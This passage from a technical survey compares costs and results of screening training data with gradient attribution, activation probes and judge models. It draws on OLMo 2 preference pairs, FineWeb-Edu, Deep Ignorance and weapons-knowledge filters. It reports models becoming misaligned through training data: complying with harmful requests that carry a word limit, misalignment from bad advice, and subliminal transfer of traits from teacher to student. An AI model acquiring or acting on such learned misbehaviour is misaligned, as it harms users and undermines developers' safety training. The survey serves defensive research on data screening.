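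For the datasets in which every example was bad, Paulo and colleagues tried a more detailed rubric. A language model rated each example for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings still changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. They couldn't identify the property that makes some bad advice more damaging.

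Fitting the curvature helped little in this setting. Paulo and colleagues also ranked examples by the cosine between gradients, which skips the fit, and this did nearly as well as EK-FAC. They report no running times but call the cosine method substantially faster, and they used it for ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. Curvature made a much larger difference in the searches of pretraining data described earlier. It may matter less for small fine-tuning sets on one subject because they contain fewer irrelevant texts for it to push down the ranking.

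Gradient scores also depend on the model that produced them. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still helped, but usually less than using OLMo's own. To get the full benefit, a developer therefore has to repeat the gradient pass for each model, whereas a classifier's ratings can be reused.

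## OLMo 2 preference data: a probe, gradients and a judge priced on the same examples

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) screened the same 378,341 training examples using activations, gradients and a judge model. They published the cost of each method and retrained the model, OLMo 2 7B, to see which ranking worked best. OLMo 2 7B comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data and intermediate checkpoints.

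The examples are preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To build the dataset, OLMo's developers sampled answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

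### Harmful requests with a word limit

After DPO, the model started complying with some harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction. One prompt asked for something harmful to say when yelling at your parents and added "(no more than 50 words)". On 120 requests of this kind, with 100 answers to each, the model gave a harmful answer 7.63% of the time. The rate was near zero before DPO, and it stayed low after DPO without the formatting instruction. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 complied about 25% of the time.

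Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour without looking for it. They took random samples of user prompts and preference pairs, measured how closely the change in the model's answer to each prompt matched each pair in activation space, and clustered the results. One cluster grouped harmful requests with pairs whose accepted answer complied and whose rejected answer refused. Others grouped prompts and pairs that shared heavier use of bold text or longer replies to greetings. This step takes little compute because the samples contained only a few hundred prompts and pairs, but someone has to read the clusters.

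Some of the harm is mild. In one of the matching pairs, the user asks for a medieval British insult, the accepted answer supplies one, and the rejected answer refuses. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether that pair is mislabelled.

### Three ways to rank a pair

The probe is a direction in activation space, built much like a persona vector. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, each with a harmful answer from the model after DPO and a harmless one from the model before DPO. They ran both answers through the earlier model and averaged the differences in activation at layer 20. A pair's score is the cosine between this direction and the pair's own difference:

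score = cos(probe, a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the accepted answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and a is the same average activation as in the persona-vector scores. On ordinary fine-tuning data, the projection difference also needs a second answer, which the model has to generate. A preference pair already contains both answers, so the probe needs only forward passes.

As a check, the researchers added the probe's direction to the earlier model's activations. Compliance with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, while compliance with the same requests without the instruction hardly changed. The direction therefore seems specific to this behaviour.

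The gradient screen is LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, designed to pick useful fine-tuning examples for a chosen task. It starts from the effect of one training step. A step on example z at learning rate η moves the weights by −ηΓ(z), where Γ(z) is the gradient after the Adam optimiser has rescaled it. The loss on a query q then changes by about −η∇L(q) · Γ(z). LESS adds up this effect over several points in training:

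score(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos(R∇L(q, θᵢ), RΓ(z, θᵢ))

The θᵢ are saved checkpoints, R is a random projection, and the formula has no curvature term. The cosine replaces the inner product because short answers have larger average gradients and would otherwise fill the top ranks.

In practice, LESS takes four steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, saving a checkpoint after each epoch.
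2. At each checkpoint, compute every example's gradient with respect to the adapter's weights and project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Do the same for the queries, without the Adam rescaling.
4. Rank the examples by their summed cosines.

The short training run supplies Adam's running averages and weights that have begun to adapt to the data. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and took plain gradients from the base model, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 49.3 to 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random selection.

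Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS by using the gradient of the DPO loss on each pair. Their queries were the 150 prompts used to build the probe, each with its harmful answer marked as accepted. The gradient index is small because LESS keeps only one vector per checkpoint for each pair, covering the whole model. With four checkpoints and two bytes per number, the index for all the pairs would take about 25 gigabytes.

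For the judge screen, a language model rated the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 100. Its prompt was two sentences long and didn't mention formatting instructions. Each pair's score was the accepted answer's rating minus the rejected answer's.

### The published bill

Xiao and Aranguri assume $2.50 an hour for an H100. The cost per pair below follows from their totals.

| Screen | H100-hours | Total cost | Cost per pair | Cost per million pairs |
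|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12 | $30 | 0.008 cents | $79 |
| LESS | 128 | $320 | 0.085 cents | $846 |
| Judge | not given | $500 | 0.13 cents | $1,322 |

The probe took 0.11 seconds of H100 time per pair, and LESS took 1.2 seconds. The same probe run took 36 hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and cost about $10.

The FLOP count explains the gap between the probe and LESS. For each token, the probe needs one forward pass, or 2N FLOPs. LESS needs about 4N at each checkpoint, because it can skip the gradients of the frozen weights. Xiao and Aranguri don't state how many checkpoints they used, but they followed the original method, which uses four, for a total of about 16N. The initial training run adds 0.8N, since it covers 5% of the data four times. The DPO loss also compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy, which adds 2N if the developer computes them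 once and saves them.

The total is 18.8N, or 9.4 times the probe's 2N. If the frozen copy has to run again at every checkpoint, the ratio rises to 12.6. The measured ratio was 10.7.

Kowal and colleagues measured a much larger gap than operation counts could explain, probably because they handled long gradients one at a time. LESS mostly avoids that problem because a LoRA gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has weights. It uses a lot of compute mainly because it repeats the pass at four checkpoints. With one checkpoint, the operation count would fall to 6.8N, which would take about 46 H100-hours and cost $116. But the ranking would probably get worse. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a single checkpoint kept only a little over half of the improvement over random selection.

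The judge's $500 covers two ratings per pair, or about 757,000 ratings at 0.066 cents each. This is a commercial price, so it is a poor measure of the compute used. An open 7-billion-parameter judge with a short rubric would need about as much compute as the probe, since both process each answer once, though it might rate the answers less well.

### What it cost to build the probe

Xiao and Aranguri say their method is over ten times cheaper than both alternatives "once trained", but their table leaves out the work of finding the 150 prompts.

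Grok 4.1 wrote 8,000 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the model before DPO and the model after it each generated 100 answers with a formatting instruction and 100 without. GPT-5-mini then rated all the answers. That makes 8,000 × 100 × 2 × 2 = 3.2 million judged answers, over four times as many as the judge screen rated in the entire dataset.

At the judge screen's price per rating, those judgements would cost about $2,100, or 70 times the $30 for running the probe. The actual cost could differ because it depends on the length of the answers and how much the judge reasons before it replies. Generating the answers would add to the cost. If they averaged 200 tokens, this would take at least six H100-hours by the FLOP count, and probably several times that because models generate text more slowly than they process it as input.

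LESS uses the same 150 prompts as queries, so it has the same set-up cost. The judge screen doesn't need them. Including set-up, the judge costs $500, the probe about $2,150 and LESS about $2,450, so the judge goes from the most expensive of the three to the cheapest. At these prices, the probe would be cheaper than the judge only for datasets of more than about 1.7 million pairs.

Most of the set-up cost comes from how narrow the behaviour is. Xiao and Aranguri kept a prompt only if the model after DPO gave some toxic answers with the formatting instruction and every other combination of model and instruction scored zero. Fewer than 2% passed. A persona vector for a broad trait needs only about 2,000 judged answers, which would cost little more than a dollar at the same rate.

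A developer could also find the same 150 prompts for less. A prompt has to pass all four tests, so the developer could start by testing the post-DPO model with the formatting instruction. Prompts that never trigger the behaviour would fail that test and need only a quarter of the answers. For the remaining prompts, the developer could stop as soon as one answer broke a rule. It is unclear whether the probe needs 150 prompts, since Xiao and Aranguri don't report results with fewer.

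Retraining takes additional compute whichever of the three screens is used. One epoch of DPO takes 6N FLOPs per token, plus 2N for the frozen copy of the model, which is about four times the compute of scoring with the probe.

### Results after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri either filtered out the highest-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected answer became the accepted one, and then repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the 120 test requests, which came from real conversations and so were separate from the prompts used to build the probe. The rate without any changes was 7.63%.

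| Pairs changed | Random | LESS | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 filtered | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| 12,000 filtered | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| 30,000 filtered | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| 3,000 switched | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| 12,000 switched | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| 30,000 switched | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

The probe did best when the researchers changed 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data. Removing those pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and switching them reduced harmful answers by 78%. LESS and the judge did better than the probe when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, and LESS was far ahead when they switched 12,000. The abstract's claim that the probe outperforms the other two therefore holds for the largest changes but not in general.

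Many of the smaller differences may be noise. Removing random pairs should have little effect at any of these sizes, but the results ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%. Xiao and Aranguri report margins of error under half a point, which reflect variation among test prompts but not among training runs. They appear to have trained one model for each entry. If retraining alone can shift the rate by 1.5 points, the three methods are indistinguishable at 12,000 filtered pairs, and the probe's lead over the judge at 30,000 is uncertain.

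Switching random labels also lowered the rate, to about 5%, so some of the benefit of switching does not depend on finding the right pairs. It may come from weakening DPO as a whole, since DPO introduced the behaviour.

The judge's results look good for the price. Removing the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest, less than 1% of the data, cut harmful answers by more than half. A judge that also rated how well each answer followed instructions did slightly better when the same number of pairs was removed, with a harmful-answer rate of 3.17%. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that adding the instruction-following rating generally made the ranking worse, but it gave a lower harmful-answer rate than the toxicity rating alone in three of the six settings.

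Filtering barely changed the maths and instruction-following scores, but it increased the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 6.8% to between 8.4% and 10.8%, depending on which of the three screens was used. Switching the labels on 30,000 pairs reduced the maths score from 72.5% to about 68% or 69%, even when the pairs were chosen at random.

### Does the probe scale better?

Filtering by LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, while filtering by the probe kept improving. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to one example, a measure that becomes noisy for examples less like the query. They think similarity between activations captures shared meaning, which remains reliable further down the ranking.

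Their other results give this explanation little support. When they switched the labels of the same 30,000 pairs that LESS had ranked highest, the rate was 2.51%, about the same as with 12,000. If LESS had chosen the extra 18,000 pairs badly, switching them should probably have done some damage too. They also tried a variant of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 directions separately and kept the highest cosine. Filtering with this variant didn't improve steadily either, with rates of 4.98%, 5.86% and 4.52% at the three sizes. Several training runs per setting would show whether the pattern is real.

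Xiao and Aranguri also used the rankings to find which of the 20 source models had supplied a disproportionate share of the suspect answers. Removing every pair with an answer from the four worst models reduced harmful answers to 2.33% for the probe, 3.28% for LESS, 3.03% for the judge and 1.17% for the probe variant, the best result.

This comparison favours the probe methods because their four models wrote about 99,000 of the accepted answers, compared with 49,000 for LESS's four and 32,000 for the judge's. It also lacks a random removal of the same size as a baseline. The approach could still save money, because a developer could probably identify the worst source models by scoring only a sample of the pairs.

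The comparison covers one behaviour in one model family. The researchers also ran their clustering on OLMo 3 7B and found that DPO raised the rate of harmful answers to certain roleplay prompts from 39.3% to 70%. They didn't trace that behaviour to training pairs and retrain, so it isn't a second test of the rankings.

### Choosing useful data from millions of examples

LESS was built to choose examples that will improve a model. The search is much the same as in a screen, but the developer keeps the highest-ranked examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared methods for this task in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, using pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection.

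Their activation method, RDS+, averages the last layer's activations over all the tokens of an example, giving later tokens more weight. It ranks examples by cosine similarity to a few sample questions and answers from the benchmark. Unlike the probe, RDS+ doesn't use subtraction, so its score also reflects subject and style.

On the smaller pool, RDS+ averaged 46.4 and LESS 44.2, compared with 42.2 for the better of two random baselines. Xia and colleagues had instead found that LESS did better than a simpler activation method that used only the last token. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LESS scored 50.2, while the activation method scored 45.0, which was below random selection.

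Most of the RDS+ lead comes from one benchmark, a programming test with 148 problems on which RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6. Without that test, RDS+ would average 48.9 and LESS 48.4. Ivison and colleagues trained one model per selection for both methods, so the remaining half-point gap means little.

On the larger pool, RDS+ improved to 50.5, while several other methods got worse. Ivison and colleagues didn't run LESS there because computing gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints was beyond their budget. *Large-Scale Data Selection* therefore shows that RDS+ beat LESS on 200,000 examples, but it doesn't compare the two on millions. Some papers, including *Influcoder*, still cite it as evidence that activations outperform gradients at larger scales.

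Ivison and colleagues count 18N FLOP per token for LESS and 4N for RDS+. Both figures look too high, because LESS computes only LoRA gradients, at about 4N per checkpoint, and RDS+ needs a single forward pass, at 2N. With those corrections, LESS takes six times as much compute as RDS+.

RDS+ took 87 H100-hours to process a pool of 4.8 million examples, which would cost about $218 at $2.50 an hour, or $45 per million. The probe on OLMo 2 had a similar cost of about $40 per million answers, or $79 per million pairs. Xia and colleagues needed 48 A100-hours to compute gradients for 270,000 examples at four checkpoints. At that speed, computing gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints would take about 780 A100-hours and cost $3,100 at $4 an hour.

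Later work on activations has improved on RDS+ but has not compared it with gradients at this scale. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a method that beat RDS+ by about 1.4 points when choosing 70,000 examples from a pool of two million.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested how far down the ranking each method remains informative. They divided a pool into ten bands by similarity to the query, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the most similar band to the least, whereas with RDS+ similarity barely predicted the loss. The LESS result is further evidence against the idea that gradient similarity becomes noisy for less similar examples, although it concerns loss on ordinary tasks, not harmful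 behaviour.

A lower loss didn't always mean better answers. With examples from Tulu 2, an older public fine-tuning set, LESS gave the best results on three of five benchmarks, but its advantage tended to shrink as more examples were selected. RDS+ and a separate text-embedding model matched or beat LESS when the examples came from Dolci Instruct, a newer pool.

Gradients may compare better with other methods at finding harmful examples than at choosing useful ones. In a test reported in *Influcoder*, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000. LESS reached an average precision of 0.659 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.404 for a method similar to RDS+, but took 21 times as long.

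## Judge models and the classifiers trained on their labels, over pretraining corpora

A judge model rated every answer in the OLMo 2 preference data for $500. A pretraining corpus can hold 20,000 times as many texts. At that scale, developers usually have a large judge label a sample, then train a classifier on those labels to score the rest.

### What one judgement costs

Vendors charge for every token a judge model reads or writes, and they charge much more for the tokens it writes. In 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, according to *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a linguistics study that used GPT-5 to classify examples of English usage.

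The output includes any reasoning the judge writes before its answer, even if the customer never sees it. *EpiLens* (2026), which describes a system for classifying epidemiology papers, reports that a call to Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 3,500 input tokens and 1,400 output tokens. About 1,200 of the output tokens are hidden reasoning and 150 are the visible answer. At GPT-5's prices, these tokens would cost 1.8 cents, three quarters of it for output. Without the reasoning, the call would cost 0.6 cents.

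Shortening the input saves less. EpiLens sends the judge fifteen excerpts from a paper, which use less than half as many tokens as the whole text. At GPT-5's prices, that would lower the cost of a call by only about a fifth.

Each judgement cost much less in the linguistics study. Its 143,933 classifications cost about $104, or 0.07 cents each, close to the price per rating on OLMo 2. Each classification used only about 121 tokens, including the instructions, so each call probably covered many examples. The listed prices imply that output made up about 90% of the bill.

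Vendors can also charge less for a cached rubric. Several have offered discounts of about half for batch jobs that can wait up to a day, which suits screening well.

### Reading a whole corpus

The table applies GPT-5's 2025 prices to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, split into 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each.

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | 15 trillion | $19 million |
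| Reading a 1,000-token rubric each time | 15 trillion | $19 million |
| Writing a 150-token answer | 2.25 trillion | $22 million |
| Writing 1,200 tokens of reasoning first | 18 trillion | $180 million |

The total is about $240 million. A cached rubric, a one-token answer and a half-price batch rate reduce it to roughly $10 million. That is still more than the $6.4 million it would cost to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same corpus, at the A100 speed and price assumed earlier.

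A developer who runs an open judge model avoids the vendor's margin but still pays for the compute. By the earlier FLOP rules, running a judge of J parameters over a corpus takes J/(3N) times as much compute as training a model of N parameters on it. A judge the same size as the model being trained therefore takes a third as much compute as the training, and a 70-billion-parameter judge takes about three times as much as training an 8-billion-parameter model.

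*PersianAnonymizer* (2026) reports how long three mixture-of-experts judges took to label 225,000 short messages on eight H200 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, took 92 minutes. Qwen3-235B, with 22 billion, took 36 minutes, and GPT-OSS-120B, with about 5 billion, took 16. At these run times, labelling a sample is affordable even with a large judge.

Small judge models have labeled very large collections in full. *propella-1* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to label about 500 million web documents for 18 properties in 3.5 hours on 3,936 A100s. That is 13,800 A100-hours, or about $55,000. At the same speed, 15 billion documents would take 413,000 A100-hours and cost $1.7 million.

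Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much GPU time annotation takes. *CodeGraph* (2026) describes a run in which a model with 3 billion active parameters annotated hundreds of millions of source-code files in about 400,000 A100-hours. Even if there were 900 million files, the run used 16 times as much GPU time per document as propella-1, despite having fewer active parameters. Longer files and longer annotations probably explain most of the difference.

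### FineWeb-Edu

The best-known example of labelling a sample comes from work on data quality. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, wanted to find the educational pages in FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. They worked in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, building up the score criterion by criterion.
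2. A small embedding model, with about 110 million parameters, turned each page into a vector.
3. The researchers fitted a linear regression from these vectors to the ratings of 410,000 pages. They left the embedding model unchanged and kept the other 50,000 pages for validation.
4. They ran the classifier over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

The fourth step took 6,000 H100-hours, which costs $15,000 at $2.50 an hour, or about a dollar per billion tokens. Having the 70-billion-parameter judge read everything would take about 1.5 million H100-hours and cost $3.7 million. Reading only the sample takes about 45 H100-hours at 1,000 tokens a page. Both judge estimates leave out the rubric and the written answers, which would add to them.

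The classifier's F1 score was 82% at the chosen threshold. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pages that should be flagged, with recall, the share of pages that should be flagged that the classifier does flag. Penedo and colleagues treated the judge's ratings as correct, so the 82% measures how well the classifier matches Llama 3's ratings. The classifier would have learned any consistent mistakes in those ratings without lowering its score.

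The classifier was useful despite its errors. The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the collection. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each of the filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. A quality filter can still work if it loses good pages and keeps some bad ones, but a safety screen has to catch nearly everything in a rare category, so an F1 of 82% would be less reassuring for a safety screen.

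### Labels that serve more than one screen

A classifier trained for one rubric is of little use for another. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a way to share the labelling compute across rubrics. A 32-billion-parameter judge labelled 104.6 million documents by subject, document type, reasoning depth and nine other categories. A distilled 0.5-billion-parameter model then labelled 23.6 billion documents (24 trillion tokens) by the same categories.

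Based on the FLOP count, the small model takes about 53,000 A100-hours, or $210,000, to read all of that text. Having the judge read its sample adds about $60,000, while having it read everything would cost $14 million. Generating the labels costs extra in each case, and the researchers shortened the output from 791 tokens to 51 to speed up generation.

Once documents have subject labels, a new screen can be limited to the relevant subjects. To find good mathematical text, the researchers ran a specialised classifier on only the 116 million documents labelled as mathematics, half a percent of the collection. A developer looking for text about pathogens could start with the documents labelled as biology or medicine. This takes less compute than screening the whole collection, but it misses any relevant document with the wrong subject label.

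To measure how much accuracy is lost with a cheaper judge, the researchers also compared each judge's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a variant of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80, the chosen 32-billion-parameter judge 0.74, and 72-billion and 14-billion-parameter models from the same family 0.70 and 0.53. Since a larger model can score lower than a smaller one, it's worth testing several judges on a few thousand documents before paying to label a large sample.

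### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied the approach to safety. They wanted a model that knew so little about making biological weapons that nobody could easily restore the knowledge after the weights became public. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The last 50 billion tokens, the annealing stage, contained more scientific text and more questions with answers.

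The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document for 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from papers on relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, pass without further checks. This stage needs no GPU. ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier with about 400 million parameters, then checks the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, some labeled by experts and others by Llama.

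They put the added compute at 0.83% of training. The main text attributes this figure to running the classifier, but their appendix shows that it covers the whole pipeline:

| Step | FLOP | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating extra training examples | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
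| Classifying the flagged documents | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25% |

Set-up therefore took 70% of the compute. The same set-up would work just as well for a larger model, and a second model could be trained on the same corpus without repeating any of the screening.

The share looks much larger when measured in GPU time. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 H100-hours. At 40% of an H100's rated peak, training one of the models would take about 22,000 H100-hours, so filtering would add 13%. At the same efficiency, classifying the flagged documents should have taken about 54 H100-hours. The GPUs were probably idle or underused for most of the run, perhaps while the CPUs matched keywords. The run cost only $7,200 at $2.50 per H100-hour, but FLOP shares understate what a pipeline like this costs in practice.

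The keyword stage caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but on a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues then trained a model with each combination of filters. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Chance is 25% on both biothreat tests.

| Filter | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, answer scored without seeing the options | MMLU |
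|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Keywords only in pretraining, both in annealing | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Keyword matching alone removed about as much dangerous knowledge as the full pipeline. The classifier mainly kept harmless documents that keyword matching would have discarded, and the benefit to general knowledge was small enough that it could be variation between training runs. When the unwanted text has a distinctive vocabulary, a developer can do most of the filtering without a GPU.

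The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, had the highest F1 score at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The researchers, who work at Anthropic but are not the team behind persona vectors, judged Sonnet too expensive to run on the whole corpus and used the small model.

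They then had Sonnet check the documents that the small model had flagged, to get some of the larger judge's accuracy at a lower cost. Models pretrained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons test than models trained on unfiltered data, and filtering with the small classifier alone worked better than this two-step filter.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that their F1 test was a poor match for the real corpus. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write both the harmful and the harmless ones. A judge can do well on such tidy examples and still misjudge messy web pages. The team also suggests that a prompt may capture the definition of harm less well than training on labelled examples. A developer should therefore check a judge on real documents from the corpus before training anything on its labels.

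At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons test from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on standard benchmarks. Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe the drop on the weapons test as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. By the same measure, keyword filtering in Deep Ignorance reduced performance by 42% on multiple-choice questions and to chance on the other biothreat test. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

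The post gives no GPU-hours, and other companies reveal even less. OpenAI reused an existing filter to remove harmful content from an open-weight model's pretraining data, according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). Reuse spreads the set-up cost over several models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual content and personal information from another recent model's corpus, but leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

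### Filters from 2026

Some newer work removes pieces of text smaller than a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that when medical tokens were filtered out, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level in medicine as they would have without filtering. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers worry about the larger models.

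*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from unwanted text. It removes the 20% of the corpus that scores highest for medical content and trains the model against the top 5%. The model therefore learns normally from any medical document the classifier misses, and is trained against any harmless document that the classifier places in the top 5%. The experiments don't vary the classifier's quality, so it is unclear how accurate it has to be.

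Discarding text also has a downside, which may grow with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that large models with enough training compute do best with no quality filter at all, and even benefit from text that looks poor. The experiments tested quality filters, not safety filters, but they suggest that false positives matter. The keyword filter in Deep Ignorance discarded over 8% of the pretraining documents, while the two-stage filter would have discarded under 1% at a threshold of 0.5.

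Some dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful science. In a post about GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic warns that some of this knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Most of these filters target knowledge, whereas the screens in earlier sections mostly target behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues warn that success with one may not carry over to the other. They cite two studies in which filtering toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data sometimes made the model easier to manipulate. They also tested models from one of those studies, by Maini and colleagues (2025), and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

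O'Brien and colleagues explain this with the hypothesis that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. They suggest that a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise facts, and that a model can pick it up from many sources. They add that a model may even need to have seen harmful text to recognise and refuse it.

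The limit doesn't apply to all training data. Filtering with a judge worked on the OLMo 2 preference pairs, probably because the relevant examples were few and recent. A behaviour that a model learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text is likely to be much harder to filter out, however accurate the classifier is.

### Traits that text doesn't show

Judges and text classifiers can only act on what is in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

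1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often picks up the teacher's preference and names cats more frequently, although the data it learned from contained only numbers. A judge model using a rubric about cats could not have flagged that data.

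Judge models can remove the more obvious traces of a teacher model's preference from its outputs. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a teacher with a preference for lions produced lists of names, and a judge with a simple prompt removed every "Lionel" and "Leo". It also removed every "Alison" and "Lyle", which have no obvious link to lions.

But removing visible traces of a teacher's preference isn't enough to keep students from learning it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tests teachers that paraphrase ordinary text, using strict checks and a second judge to confirm that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Students still became more likely to prefer the teacher's favorite animal. For dolphins, the increase was 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and 18 when the text explicitly contradicted it.

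*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests three gradient methods on three models. When the researchers removed individual tokens, EK-FAC, which fits the curvature of the loss, prevented a significant part of the subliminal learning, while the two methods based on the cosine between gradients did little. Every method worked less well when they removed whole examples, as most screens do. Fitting the curvature added little on openly bad advice but seems to matter more when the text shows no sign of the problem, so the cases that most need gradients may also need the method that takes more compute.

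How much this should worry a developer depends on how often such data occurs. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and usually weakened or vanished when they changed the system prompt. One student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers under its training prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Pretraining updates all the weights, so these results give some reason to expect less of a problem there. However, they come from small open models and harmless preferences, and Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

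The evidence for transmission is also mostly limited to teachers and students built from the same model. Synthetic data from a developer's own earlier model fits that description, but web pages written by people don't. For the synthetic data, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each example and testing that model for bad traits. The work this check takes depends on the number of source models, not the size of the dataset.

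A reader can recognise most of the harmful data that researchers have identified, including the insecure code, bad medical advice and hateful monologue in earlier sections. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly. The lists and maths questions that undid a model's safety training are an exception. Researchers may have missed other exceptions, since they find much of the harmful data they study by reading it.

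### Falling prices

Judge models are quickly getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. For the most cost-effective models at each point, that price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and model design, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

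The threefold estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22 for the science test, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The decline also depends on how capable the model has to be. The price fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest range of scores on that test and 31 for the highest. Recognising a toxic answer is probably an easy task, so its price may be falling at the slower rate. The price of applying subtler rubrics that need a strong model should fall faster.

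The $10 million pass over 15 trillion tokens would cost about $400,000 in two years if prices fell fivefold each year, or $3.5 million at the slower rate. The developer would save this much only by keeping to the same level of model performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

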